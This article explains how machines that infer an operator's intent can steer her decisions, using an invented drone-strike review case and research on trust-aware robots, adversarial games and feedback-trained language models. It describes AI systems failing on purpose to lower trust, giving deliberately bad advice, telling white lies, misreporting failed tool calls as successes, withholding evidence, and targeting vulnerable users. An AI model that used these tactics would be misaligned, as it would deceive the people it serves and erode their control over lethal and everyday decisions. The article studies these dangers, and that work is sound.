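# Manipulation of a Human Operator by a Machine That Predicts Intent

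## What is a machine that predicts its operator's intent, and why might it manipulate her?

A machine that predicts its operator's intent is a computer system that estimates what she is trying to do and adjusts what it shows her or does for her accordingly. Engineers have built such systems since the 1980s, at first to help military pilots who had more information in front of them than they could take in. But if a system can estimate what its operator will choose and also controls what she sees before she chooses, whoever sets its objective can use it to push her toward a particular choice. If she is deciding whether to kill someone, it becomes unclear how far the decision is still hers.

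The operator is the person who must approve, reject or supervise what the machine proposes or does. Intent inference means estimating her goal or her next choice from her behaviour, from physiological signals such as heart rate, or from brain signals. An operator model is the machine's stored estimate of how this operator thinks, trusts and decides. It can be as simple as a table of how often she has accepted each kind of recommendation. An adaptive machine changes what it shows or does according to that model.

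### How a machine infers a goal

Intent inference assumes that people act towards goals, which would make each act evidence about the goal behind it. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after an act is proportional to the goal's probability before the act, multiplied by how likely the act would be if the person had that goal.

Suppose a helicopter crew meets an unexpected enemy vehicle, and the software must infer whether the crew intends to attack it or slip past it. (All the figures here are invented.) Before the crew does anything, the probability of an attack is 30 per cent. The pilot then turns a sensor onto the vehicle, which 80 per cent of crews do when they intend to attack and 40 per cent do when they intend to slip past. This gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for attacking and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for slipping past, so the probability of an attack rises to 0.24 / 0.52, or 46 per cent.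 Next the pilot opens the weapons page, which 60 per cent of attacking crews do but only 10 per cent of the others. The new values are 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 and 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.028, and the probability of an attack rises to 0.144 / 0.172, or 84 per cent.

The operator model uses a record of this pilot's own habits to correct an estimate based on pilots in general. If she habitually checks her weapons, so that she opens the page half the time even when she plans to slip past, the same two acts leave the probability of an attack at 51 per cent. The machine can then predict her next act by working out how likely that act is under each goal and weighting the answers by the probabilities of the goals. This calculation assumes that her acts are independent of one another once the goal is fixed, which real acts often are not.

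### From the Pilot's Associate to language models

The first large military systems reasoned more simply. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, and one aim was a Pilot's Associate to assist with all decisions and planning in the cockpit, according to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025). The software inferred the pilot's intent mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, say that Lockheed and McDonnell-Douglas received the two development awards in 1985 and that the programme began in February 1986; by 1991 each team had completed a simulated full mission. Cox (2009), in *A UAV Pilot's Associate*, says the whole programme ran from 1986 to 1992.

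Adapting to the individual was part of the idea early on. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990), written by three people who worked on the Associate, described an expert system that tailored its real-time responses to a pilot's flying style. The developers chose the word "associate" with care. Miller and Dorneich explain that human and machine were to share the same goals, and that anything the machine did on its own initiative was to serve the operator's goals, with her authorisation wherever feasible.

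The US Army's successor, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, inferred the intentions of helicopter crews deciding whether to attack. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes software that compared the crew's manoeuvres, weapon movements and communications with templates of known plans. In the paper's example mission, an unexpected threat appears, and threat symbols replace navigation symbols on the map. When the software infers that the crew means to engage, a weapons page may replace the flight page on the copilot's display. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the inferred tasks in words, and the pilot could press them to overrule the inference.

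Eight pilots flew the system in a full-mission simulator in early 1998, with intent inference working for only one task, reacting to an unexpected threat. They reported that the software frequently recognised the task when it was appropriate (an average of 4.15 on a five-point scale), and that it seldom, or now and then, triggered the task when they meant to carry on past the threat (2.40). All eight left every adaptive display function on throughout their full missions, although they could have switched any off. The questionnaire answers come from a small group and measure acceptance, not whether a changed display ever changed a decision.

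The kind of probabilistic inference shown above reached office software in the 1990s. Miller and Dorneich trace Microsoft's Office Assistant, the unpopular animated paper clip, to a research project called Lumiere that used Bayesian models of users' goals. They consider the Office Assistant the most widely deployed associate of its time.

Augmented cognition, a research field that American military agencies were supporting by the early 2000s, also drew evidence from the operator's body. In an interview with the magazine Avionics (2005), the naval psychologist Dylan Schmorrow listed the minimum components: sensors for the user's state, gauges to evaluate the readings, an adaptive interface, and an architecture to join them. The field focused mainly on workload, so that a display could show less detail when the operator was close to her limit. These systems changed almost nothing except displays,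 whereas the cockpit associates could also act on sensors, flight controls and weapons. Miller and Dorneich thought the newer field had neglected to give the operator explicit ways to instruct and limit the system, which the associates' designers had learned to do from wary pilots. They warned against "relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent."

They also suggested that such a system could learn about its user by recording which display changes she accepted or rejected. This is a sensible way to fit a display to a person, but it also produces a record of which displays she goes along with.

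Brain-computer interfaces, which connect brain activity to a computer, measure activity in the brain itself. In *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, Munyon (2018) notes that an earlier review of military uses assumed that information would flow only from brain to machine. Implanted stimulators for epilepsy had since shown that one device can both analyse brain activity and modify it. A military device that did both could influence its user without a screen, though Munyon was describing where research might lead, not equipment in service.

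Current decision aids still mostly use screen displays. Leidos, a defence contractor, has demonstrated battle-management software on the F-15EX fighter, and Forecast International treats it as a new attempt at the Pilot's Associate idea. Language models add conversation. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) describes chatbots and other language interfaces through which operators could give complex instructions, receive updates and ask for clarification. A machine can infer more about an operator's intent from conversation than from her use of a cockpit panel, because a typed question such as "how sure are we about the second building?" is evidence of both what she wants and what is holding her back.

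### Three uses of a prediction

A machine that predicts its operator's intent can use the prediction to help her, for example by opening the weapons page when she is about to need it. It can also act before she asks, plotting a route or drafting a report, with the prediction taking the place of an instruction. Or it can use the prediction to influence what she chooses, by comparing several possible displays, estimating what she would decide after seeing each, and presenting the one most likely to produce a particular decision.

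Serving her and acting ahead of her can both go badly wrong, especially if the machine has some control over weapons. But both succeed only when they match what she was actually trying to do, so a wrong guess counts as a failure. Shaping succeeds when it produces an outcome set by something other than her own judgment, which is why it raises the worry about manipulation.

A machine might manipulate its operator because someone intends it to, such as a commander impatient with refusals or an intruder who has gained access to the software. It could also happen without anyone intending it. If developers score an adaptive machine by how often operators accept its proposals, a display that gets operators to accept scores well whether or not it helps them judge.

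A machine needs largely the same technical ingredients to help its operator as to harm her. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a cooperative machine needs at least two models: one of the person's tasks and goals, to anticipate her needs, and one of what she believes about the machine's own tasks and goals, so that it can behave in ways she can interpret and offer explanations that suit her. Most of the book concerns cooperation, but it also shows how the same models can support obfuscation and lies. Sreedharan and his colleagues worry particularly about people who mistake such a machine for a simple tool and don't notice that it is modelling them. Their argument shows that a machine could use these models to deceive, but experiments are needed to find out how well this works on a trained operator.

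### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and the strike-review case

In this section, rational persuasion means offering a person reasons that the influencer believes are good and leaving her to weigh them. Coercion means using threats or force to leave her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. A colleague who shows the operator a second video because it settles the identity of a vehicle is persuading her. A superior who threatens to end her career unless she approves a strike is coercing her. If the colleague instead waits until she is tired and withholds the video that would make her hesitate, most people would call that manipulation.

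Steering, by contrast, is a neutral term for choosing what the operator sees because it will probably lead her to a particular choice, whether or not that influence is manipulative.

In an invented example, the strike-review case, an operator sits at a console and reviews proposed strikes. For each strike, an adaptive machine selects the evidence she sees, such as clips of surveillance video, an intercepted call, an analyst's note or an estimate of who else is nearby. She can approve the strike, reject it or ask for more evidence. The machine also has a model of her, built from her earlier reviews. According to the model, she tends to approve when an intercepted call comes first, slows down when she sees signs of family life around a building, and asks fewer questions late in a shift.

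Tonight's proposal concerns a man in a parked car outside a house. Everything the machine could show the operator is genuine. It serves her if it brings up the street camera because she always asks for it, and it acts ahead of her if it requests a new drone pass before she asks. But it could also open with the intercept and leave the courtyard footage two clicks away, because its model predicts that she is most likely to approve with that arrangement. She would then think honestly about what is in front of her and approve.

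Nobody has lied to the operator or threatened her, and she pressed the button herself. Meaningful human control is the requirement that a human's judgment, and not only a button press, governs the use of force. The strike-review case is hard because she certainly used her judgment.

### Nearby concerns in military ethics

Miller and Dorneich raised part of this worry in 2006. They wrote that the laws of war require a human to give the final authorisation of force, so an automated system might run into legal trouble even if it only reduced the human's control over the information she uses to decide. They were concerned with loss of control, and a machine that manipulates her goes further by choosing the information for its effect on her.

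Others focus on operators' deference to machines. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, consider weapon software that adapts continuously to its user, including to her cognitive load. They expect that if such software succeeds, the human will gradually be pushed out, first into supervision and finally into the role of a "killswitch operator" who watches over a system that is always on. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, fears that soldiers who see human qualities in their machines will begin to treat them as moral authorities. He links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In both accounts the operator gives up her judgment more or less unprompted, and the machine doesn't need to predict what she will do. Munyon raises a different danger, that an adversary could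 subvert a brain-computer interface designed to enhance a soldier.

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest recent survey of such concerns. A horizon scan is a structured exercise in which experts propose and rank problems they expect to emerge. In this one, 33 participants from eight countries proposed and scored 62 issues concerning the military use of AI to enhance human performance. Twenty of the participants met in Boston in June 2022 to settle on a final list of twelve issues.

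The issues on that list that the group placed more than ten years off include hackable neural devices, AI as an aid to military decision-makers, training for people who work with AI-assisted systems, and pressure on soldiers to accept enhancement. Participants raised two concerns closer to the strike-review case only in the surrounding discussion: soldiers becoming passive elements in a decision system, and epistemic dependency, where a person comes to rely on the machine for what she knows.

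Manipulation of an operator by a machine that predicts her intent is not among the twelve issues. The omission is weak evidence that the experts thought it unimportant, since novelty counted in the scan alongside plausibility and impact, and the group met some months before ChatGPT's public release. One listed issue, neurocognitive monitoring, comes close. Hereth and colleagues describe using data about how adversaries think to sharpen messages and so affect their decisions, but they expect the same technologies to help a military's own intelligence operators avoid cognitive traps that an enemy has set.

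## How does predicting a choice become steering it?

A machine can predict an operator's choice perfectly without affecting it. In the strike-review case, the machine could guess whether the operator will approve and write the guess to a log that nobody opens until her shift is over. If it also shows every operator the same evidence in the same order, its guesses do not affect what she does.

To steer her, the machine also needs an objective that depends on what she decides. A prediction of her verdict is useful to it if its developers score it on approvals or on how often her verdicts turn out to be right, but not if they score it on how fast the video loads. The machine needs some freedom over what she sees, such as which clips come up, in what order and in how much detail. It could make a first attempt with a model of operators in general, but it needs feedback from her responses to learn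 how she differs from them, or that a display has stopped working on her.

Engineers have combined all of these parts in one decision aid, with good intentions. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) recruited 221 people online for a simulated reconnaissance mission to search buildings for gunmen. Before entering each building, participants chose light or heavy armour, with advice from a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time. The display could show the robot's recommendation alone, the recommendation and a bar with its sensor reading, or both of these and seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers used the participants' responses to fit a model that infers a person's trust from whether she follows the advice, and her workload from how long she takes. A controller then uses both estimates to decide how much information to show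 her next.

In the fitted model, a person agrees with the robot about 98 per cent of the time when her trust is high and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is low. A display that moves her from one state to the other therefore largely determines whether she follows the robot's advice.

### Two objectives for the same display

The difference between steering and informing is easier to see in symbols. Let d be a display the machine could show, a the operator's action, and m the operator model. P(a | d, m) is the machine's estimate of how likely she is to take action a after seeing d, and R(a) is the reward its designers attach to that action. A steering machine chooses

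d* = argmax over d of Σₐ P(a | d, m) × R(a)

For each display, the machine multiplies the reward of every possible action by the predicted probability of that action and adds up the results. It then shows the display with the highest total.

An informing machine aims at her beliefs. Let p be the probability that the target is a combatant, given all the evidence the machine holds, and let q(d, m) be the probability she would arrive at after seeing d. The machine chooses

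d* = argmin over d of | q(d, m) − p |

Her action does not appear in the second formula, so the machine's score is the same whether she approves or rejects. Both formulas contain m, so knowing that a machine models its operator isn't enough to tell which kind it is. For example, an informing machine might also show a tired operator fewer items if more would only confuse her.

The second formula still has weaknesses. Someone has to decide which facts count, and a display could leave the operator well informed about the target but unaware of the family next door. The value p is only the machine's own estimate. The machine could also use false information to lead her to the right number, unless its designers require everything it shows her to be true.

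Many objectives lie between the two, because they reward her action only when it suits the facts. Akash and colleagues wanted correct decisions, made quickly. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20. When the robot recommends light armour, it is wrong three times in ten, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour anyway takes 7. On decisions alone, the controller therefore scores better if people distrust a recommendation of light armour and trust a recommendation of heavy armour. The researchers call this calibrating trust, and some distrust is healthy when a robot is wrong so often. But the calculation uses only the average rate at which people comply at each level of trust, so the score is the same whether or not a participant has noticed from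 the thermal images that this particular recommendation is wrong.

### Two true reports

The machine in the strike-review case can steer the operator without saying anything false, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the odds that the man in the parked car is a combatant are 1:1 before any report arrives. The machine has two true reports. One is an intercepted call, which is six times as likely if he is a combatant as if he is not, so it multiplies the odds by 6. The other is courtyard footage of him with children, which is a quarter as likely if he is a combatant as if he is not, so it multiplies the odds by 1/4. This relies on the same independence assumption as the helicopter example. The operator takes whatever she sees at face value and approves the strike if her probability that he is a combatant is above 80 per cent.

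| What she sees | Odds that he is a combatant | Her probability | Does she approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither report | 1:1 | 50% | No |
| Footage only | 1:4 | 20% | No |
| Both reports | 3:2 | 60% | No |
| Call only | 6:1 | 86% | Yes |

An informing machine shows her both reports. A machine whose developers reward approvals, and which knows her threshold, shows her only the call.

Rewarding correct decisions would not solve the problem. On all the evidence, there is a 60 per cent chance that the man is a combatant, so an approval would be correct 60 per cent of the time and a refusal 40 per cent. A machine that earns one point for each correct decision would still do better by hiding the footage. It conflicts with the operator because her 80 per cent threshold means that she considers a wrongful approval four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while the machine's scoring counts both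 mistakes equally. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) examines how a milder mismatch of this kind affects a human's trust in a robot during a reconnaissance task, where the two may weigh the human's safety against the length of the mission differently.

The example also depends on her not knowing how the machine selects what to show her. If she knew that it had footage and would show it only if the footage favoured approval, she could infer what was missing, multiply the odds by 1/4 herself and return to 60 per cent. Even a suspicion would help her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that footage exists, that any footage would show family life for 20 per cent of combatants and 80 per cent of other people, and that the machine hides footage of family life and shows any other footage. She should then expect no footage for 60 per cent of combatants (0.5 + 0.5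 × 0.2) and 90 per cent of others (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). Seeing none, she would cut the odds from 6:1 to 4:1, which is exactly 80 per cent, and would no longer approve.

### Trust as a hidden variable

A machine that works with the same person for a long time can also influence how much she trusts it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a planning problem, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP describes a task as states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. The machine cannot observe part of the state, so it keeps a probability for each value that part might have. Here the hidden part is the human's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

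The task was to clear a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for something, the human could let it continue or step in and pick up the object herself. If the robot succeeded, the team gained 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. If the human stepped in, the team scored zero for that object.

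After every move the robot revises its estimate of her trust. Write θ for her trust before the move, θ′ for her trust after it, b for the robot's probabilities over trust levels, x for what is on the table, and e for how the robot's attempt turned out. The revision has the form

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, e) × P(her action | x, robot's action, θ) × b(θ)

The robot first uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of her trust from her action, and then adjusts the estimate for the effect of what she has just watched. As an invented example, suppose trust is either high or low, with equal probability, and people leave the glass to the robot 80 per cent of the time when their trust is high and 20 per cent of the time when it is low. If she leaves the glass to the robot, the probability that her trust is high rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the robot then lifts the glass safely, and such a success moves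 half of the people with low trust to high trust, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

The robot plans its actions to maximise the team's total reward over the whole task, averaged over the ways the operator might respond, with slightly less weight on later rewards. Chen and colleagues note that these actions can earn reward immediately and can also reveal or change her trust so that later actions earn more.

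The person's trust in the robot affects the order in which it clears the table. If she thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, letting it take the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) points to the team on average, which is positive only if p is above 75 per cent. Letting it take a bottle is worth p points, which is never negative, so even a distrustful person has no reason to interfere. Each bottle she watches it move safely also raises her p for the glass. Under the formula Chen and colleagues use for her behaviour, raising p from 60 to 90 per cent increases the chance that she leaves the glass to the robot from 14 to 86 per cent.

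A model of behaviour that included trust fitted data from 222 online participants slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), but it also had more parameters.

Then they compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and reached for the most valuable object first, which was the glass. In one experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot online and chose whether to step in. In another, 20 people worked with a real robot arm. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. With that robot, online participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. Participants working with the real arm never stepped in for the can, and stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass.

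The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention it avoided would have been unnecessary. Changes in average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, and Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes having a larger effect than later ones. The experiments also largely compared two fixed orders, bottles first or glass first. They are therefore good evidence that the order of a machine's actions changes what people let it do, but weaker evidence that the robot accurately predicted each person's choices.

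In the strike-review case, the equivalent of the bottles would be a run of proposals at the start of a shift that nobody would dispute. A doubtful proposal could follow once the operator had got used to agreeing.

Chen and colleagues also used the model to plan what the robot should do if it were likely to break the glass. They set the chance of failure at 90 per cent and allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object. In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the human trusts it. If she steps in, it goes on to the glass, since she will probably step in there too. If she lets it take the can, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that, by the time it reaches for the glass, she no longer trusts it and takes the glass herself. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The calculation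 produced the tactic of deliberate failure without anyone programming it. Chen and colleagues did not test this version of the robot with human participants.

The plan leaves her with a more accurate belief about the glass, which the robot would have dropped, and a less accurate one about the bottles, which it could have moved easily. The model cannot capture the second effect because it represents her trust as a single number for the whole robot. It also assumes that people will not expect a robot to deceive them, much as the operator with the two reports believes what the display shows.

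Later studies have found other ways to influence trust. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, also treated trust as hidden, but their robot could ask its supervisor for help. Their estimates suggest that asking for help with complex tasks can increase trust, and in experiments with people their trust-aware policy outperformed the best policy that ignored trust. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, note that people often work out a robot's objective by assuming that it acts rationally. A robot that accounts for this can choose actions based on what people will conclude from them, and so pursue its objective more efficiently. The effect in their user study was mild and arguably welcome, as the robot's behaviour became more communicative and people got more involved.

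### When distrust becomes useful

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) examines what a machine should do if it expects a distrustful person to do the opposite of what it recommends. The study, supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, simulated a reconnaissance mission over 15 sites. At each site, a robot scans for threats and recommends that the human either wear heavy protective gear or go in without it. The gear takes time to put on, but a human without it gets hurt if there is a threat.

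The model keeps two running totals, α for her good experiences with the robot and β for her bad ones, and her expected trust is α / (α + β). A correct recommendation adds 10 to α and a wrong one adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. In the reverse-psychology model, she follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust and otherwise does the opposite. In the more common disuse model, she relies on her own judgment when she doesn't follow the advice.

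Suppose the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance of a threat at a site. With the penalties that Guo and colleagues assign to injury and delay, the expected penalty is 59.9 points if the operator goes in with the gear and 99.6 if she goes in without it. If α is 50 and β is 100, her trust is one third. When the robot honestly recommends the gear, she wears it one time in three, and the expected penalty is about 86. If it instead recommends the more dangerous option, going without, she wears the gear two times in three, which protects her better and lowers the expected penalty to about 73.

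Bad advice also makes further bad advice more useful to the robot. If there is a threat, β rises to 120 and her trust falls to 29 per cent, so she becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. Guo and colleagues found that a robot planning only for mission performance would lower trust further once it was low. Even when trust was roughly neutral, the robot tended to give bad advice, because that made the human predictable sooner. With an accurate robot, missions that began with low trust ended with trust at 22 per cent and scored better (−768) than missions that began with high trust (−798). When the robot used the disuse model instead, it had no reason to give bad advice.

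The robot scored worse when it had the wrong model of its operator. When it expected the simulated human to respond to reverse psychology but she actually relied on her own judgment, missions that began with low trust scored −809, compared with −711 for a robot with the right model.

To correct the behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's objective for each recommendation that matched the facts, because such recommendations build trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the fifteenth. When several sites remained, the robot now gave honest advice at most levels of trust. At the last site it would still give bad advice to a distrustful human, because there were no later sites where trust would matter. The bonus barely lowered the average score when trust started high. When trust started low and the human actually did the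 opposite of what the robot recommended, the average score fell from −768 to −833.

*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) proposes a bonus that lets designers limit the loss of performance in advance. The bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for the human's trust before and after a step and γ is the weight on future rewards. When the bonuses for a whole mission are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where the human's trust starts and ends. Designers can therefore limit the loss of performance by limiting how much Φ can vary at the end.

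In their simulation, the largest bonus made the robot advise honestly in most states of trust. As a side effect, it also made distrustful humans more valuable to the robot than trusting ones, apparently because a distrustful human's trust could rise further.

Both studies were simulations with no human participants, and the 2021 paper's support for reverse psychology comes from research on how people treat one another. The studies show that a machine whose objective contains only the human's safety and the time taken can arrive at dishonest advice, if its model of her predicts that dishonesty will serve that objective better. In principle, a machine scored on approvals could recommend rejection to an operator who rejects whatever it seems to favor.

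### Explanations and white lies

A machine can also affect what operators believe by answering when they ask why it did something. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes a method called model reconciliation. The machine has a model of the task, M^R, which covers its goals, its abilities and the state of the world. The person has her own idea of that model, M_h^R. When the machine does something that makes sense under M^R but looks odd under M_h^R, it searches for the smallest set of changes, E, so that its behaviour makes sense under M_h^R + E. It gives those changes as its explanation.

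In Kambhampati's example, a search-and-rescue robot finds debris blocking the shortest route. Its commander is elsewhere and has only the original map. The robot can clear the debris and take the route she expects, or take a longer one and tell her that the shortest is blocked. It doesn't send her the whole updated map, because she would have to study it and most of it is irrelevant to her question.

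In an honest explanation, every change moves her model of the machine, M_h^R, closer to the machine's real model, M^R. Kambhampati points out that a machine could tell white lies by moving M_h^R towards some other model, as a personal assistant might to get its user to eat healthily, and the method works just as well for this. The rescue robot could report debris on a clear route because its real reason would take too long to explain. Whether such a lie is acceptable when it helps the team is a separate, moral question.

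Sreedharan and colleagues show that the machine would need little change to lie. It would run the same search without the rule that each change to the operator's model must be true. That leaves many more combinations to search, so lying may well take more computation than telling the truth. Designers could narrow the search by letting the machine only delete facts from her model, which produces lies by omission. Sreedharan and colleagues also concede that an honest minimal explanation comes close to a lie by omission, since it may rely on the person's false beliefs to stay short. If the strike-review operator asks why a proposal is at the top of her list, "because of the intercepted call" might be true and sufficient, and still leave her unaware of the footage.

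A machine that lies for the team's benefit also has to be right about what benefits the team. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a faulty sensor or an overlooked factor could turn a well-meant lie into a disaster, and that people might forgive it less readily than an honest mistake.

### Steering that nobody designed

In the cases so far, designers built a model of the human into the machine, but training on approval can have the same effect without a built-in model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine starts by choosing at random between two ways of laying out a proposal. Operators approve 70 per cent of proposals when the intercepted call comes first and 55 per cent when the footage comes first. If each round of training scales each layout's frequency in proportion to its approval rate, the call comes first in 56 per cent of proposals after one round and in 92 per cent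 after ten. If the machine also knows which operator is on duty, training can settle on different layouts for different operators.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies the users had liked and away from those they had disliked, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

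Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users tended to react badly when it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave higher ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This omission is the closest parallel to the operator who never sees the courtyard footage, though Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up was unrealistic.

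The researchers then tested a setting that resembled therapy, in which most users gave sensible feedback and only some rewarded the model for encouraging behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In effect, it had learned an operator model that nobody had specified. Recognition was fairly easy, however, because the researchers gave each of these users a background description that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. An operator's console would have no such description, but it might have a long record of what she had approved and what she had seen beforehand.

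The results come from simulated users and one small model, so they don't show how often real people would reward this behaviour or how a larger model would respond. Developers might not notice the manipulation, because after training the manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

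Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate strategy. More often it contained arguments that the rewarded reply was good for the user, so a developer searching it for a plan to manipulate might not find one.

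## Have machines steered people this way in experiments?

Machines have steered people this way in experiments, although mostly in short, artificial tasks with little at stake. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using records of people who had played it normally. This network served as an operator model. They then trained a second network, which they call the adversary, to steer players by controlling what they see or win. The adversary practised on the first network because learning to steer by trial and error takes far more games than volunteers could play. After this training, they tested the adversary on new people.

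### Three laboratory games

In the first game, a player repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary's objective was to get her to choose one particular square as often as possible. Before each turn it set which squares would pay, but each square had to pay exactly 25 times over the whole game. A player who chose the same square every time would therefore win 25 cents, whichever square it was.

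Dezfouli and his colleagues fitted the predictive network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These players chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. Simulated games suggest that the adversary tended to assign rewards to the other square on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so she seldom saw it rewarded. Each face she saw correctly showed whether her choice had earned a reward, just as both reports in the strike-review case were true.

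The researchers compared the 70 per cent with the 50 per cent they would expect from someone with no preference. A control group with randomly placed rewards would have been a better comparison, since people may favour one square even without steering, though probably not 70 per cent of the time.

The adversary also needed the right model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts its estimate of each option's value after every result. In simulations against the network that imitates people, that version got the target choice only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the adversary trained on human data. The latter got 70 per cent with real players. The difference may be partly because the network was trained on data from a different group of people. It was also trained only on normal play, and an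 adversary can create situations in which its predictions are less reliable.

A later modelling analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, used much smaller networks to examine how an adversary changes choices in this kind of game. It found a significant shift only in the choice pattern people tend towards after going unrewarded. This fits the tactic in the simulated games, where the player keeps trying the other square at the wrong moments and learns that doing so brings no reward.

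The second game tested attention. Players saw 350 shapes, one at a time, and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which appeared a tenth of the time. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about the individual player. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary had placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake. The difference in errors is small, but this experiment did have a proper comparison group. Careless players do not explain the difference, because the analysis left out anyone who made 32 errors or more. A machine in the strike-review case could likewise save doubtful proposals for late in the operator's shift.

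The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to send back. The adversary played the partner after training on data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random. One version was built to earn as much as possible for itself, and another was built to leave both sides with equal totals.

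The selfish version, which 209 people faced, earned significantly more than the random partner or the fair version. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The robot that moved the plastic bottles before reaching for the wine glass used early successes similarly, but to benefit the team. With 155 other people, the fair version left a significantly smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than the random partner did. The selfish and fair versions used the same model of human players and differed only in their objectives.

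### Reasons chosen for their effect

An operator who reviews strikes receives something more like advice with reasons. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether changing only the reasons can steer people. Their participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI system gave a recommendation, which was right 62 to 86 per cent of the time depending on the task. As an explanation, it scored how much each feature of the case, such as a defendant's age or earlier offences, had contributed to the recommendation.

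Li and Yin first trained a small neural network to predict a participant's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They needed little data for this. For each task, 42 to 80 people made 15 decisions each, and the network predicted 65 to 79 per cent of decisions correctly. The researchers then searched for explanations that the network predicted would lead people to a decision chosen in advance. The scores in each explanation still had to add up in favour of the AI system's recommendation, so that the explanation would not openly contradict the advice. But the search did not use any information about the AI system's workings, so the new scores did not describe how the system had reached its recommendation.

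The decisions chosen in advance were discriminatory. In the reoffending task, for example, the target was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white defendant. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the altered explanations, while others saw explanations from one of two standard methods. Everyone saw the same recommendations.

Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often participants made false positives about each group, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend, and how often they made false negatives. The altered explanations significantly increased unfairness in false positives for the income and reoffending tasks, and in false negatives for the biased-text task. For toxic text, the increase in false positives was only marginally significant. Li and Yin conclude that such explanations easily influence people, which is somewhat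 stronger than their evidence supports, because two measures in four tasks produced only three significant results.

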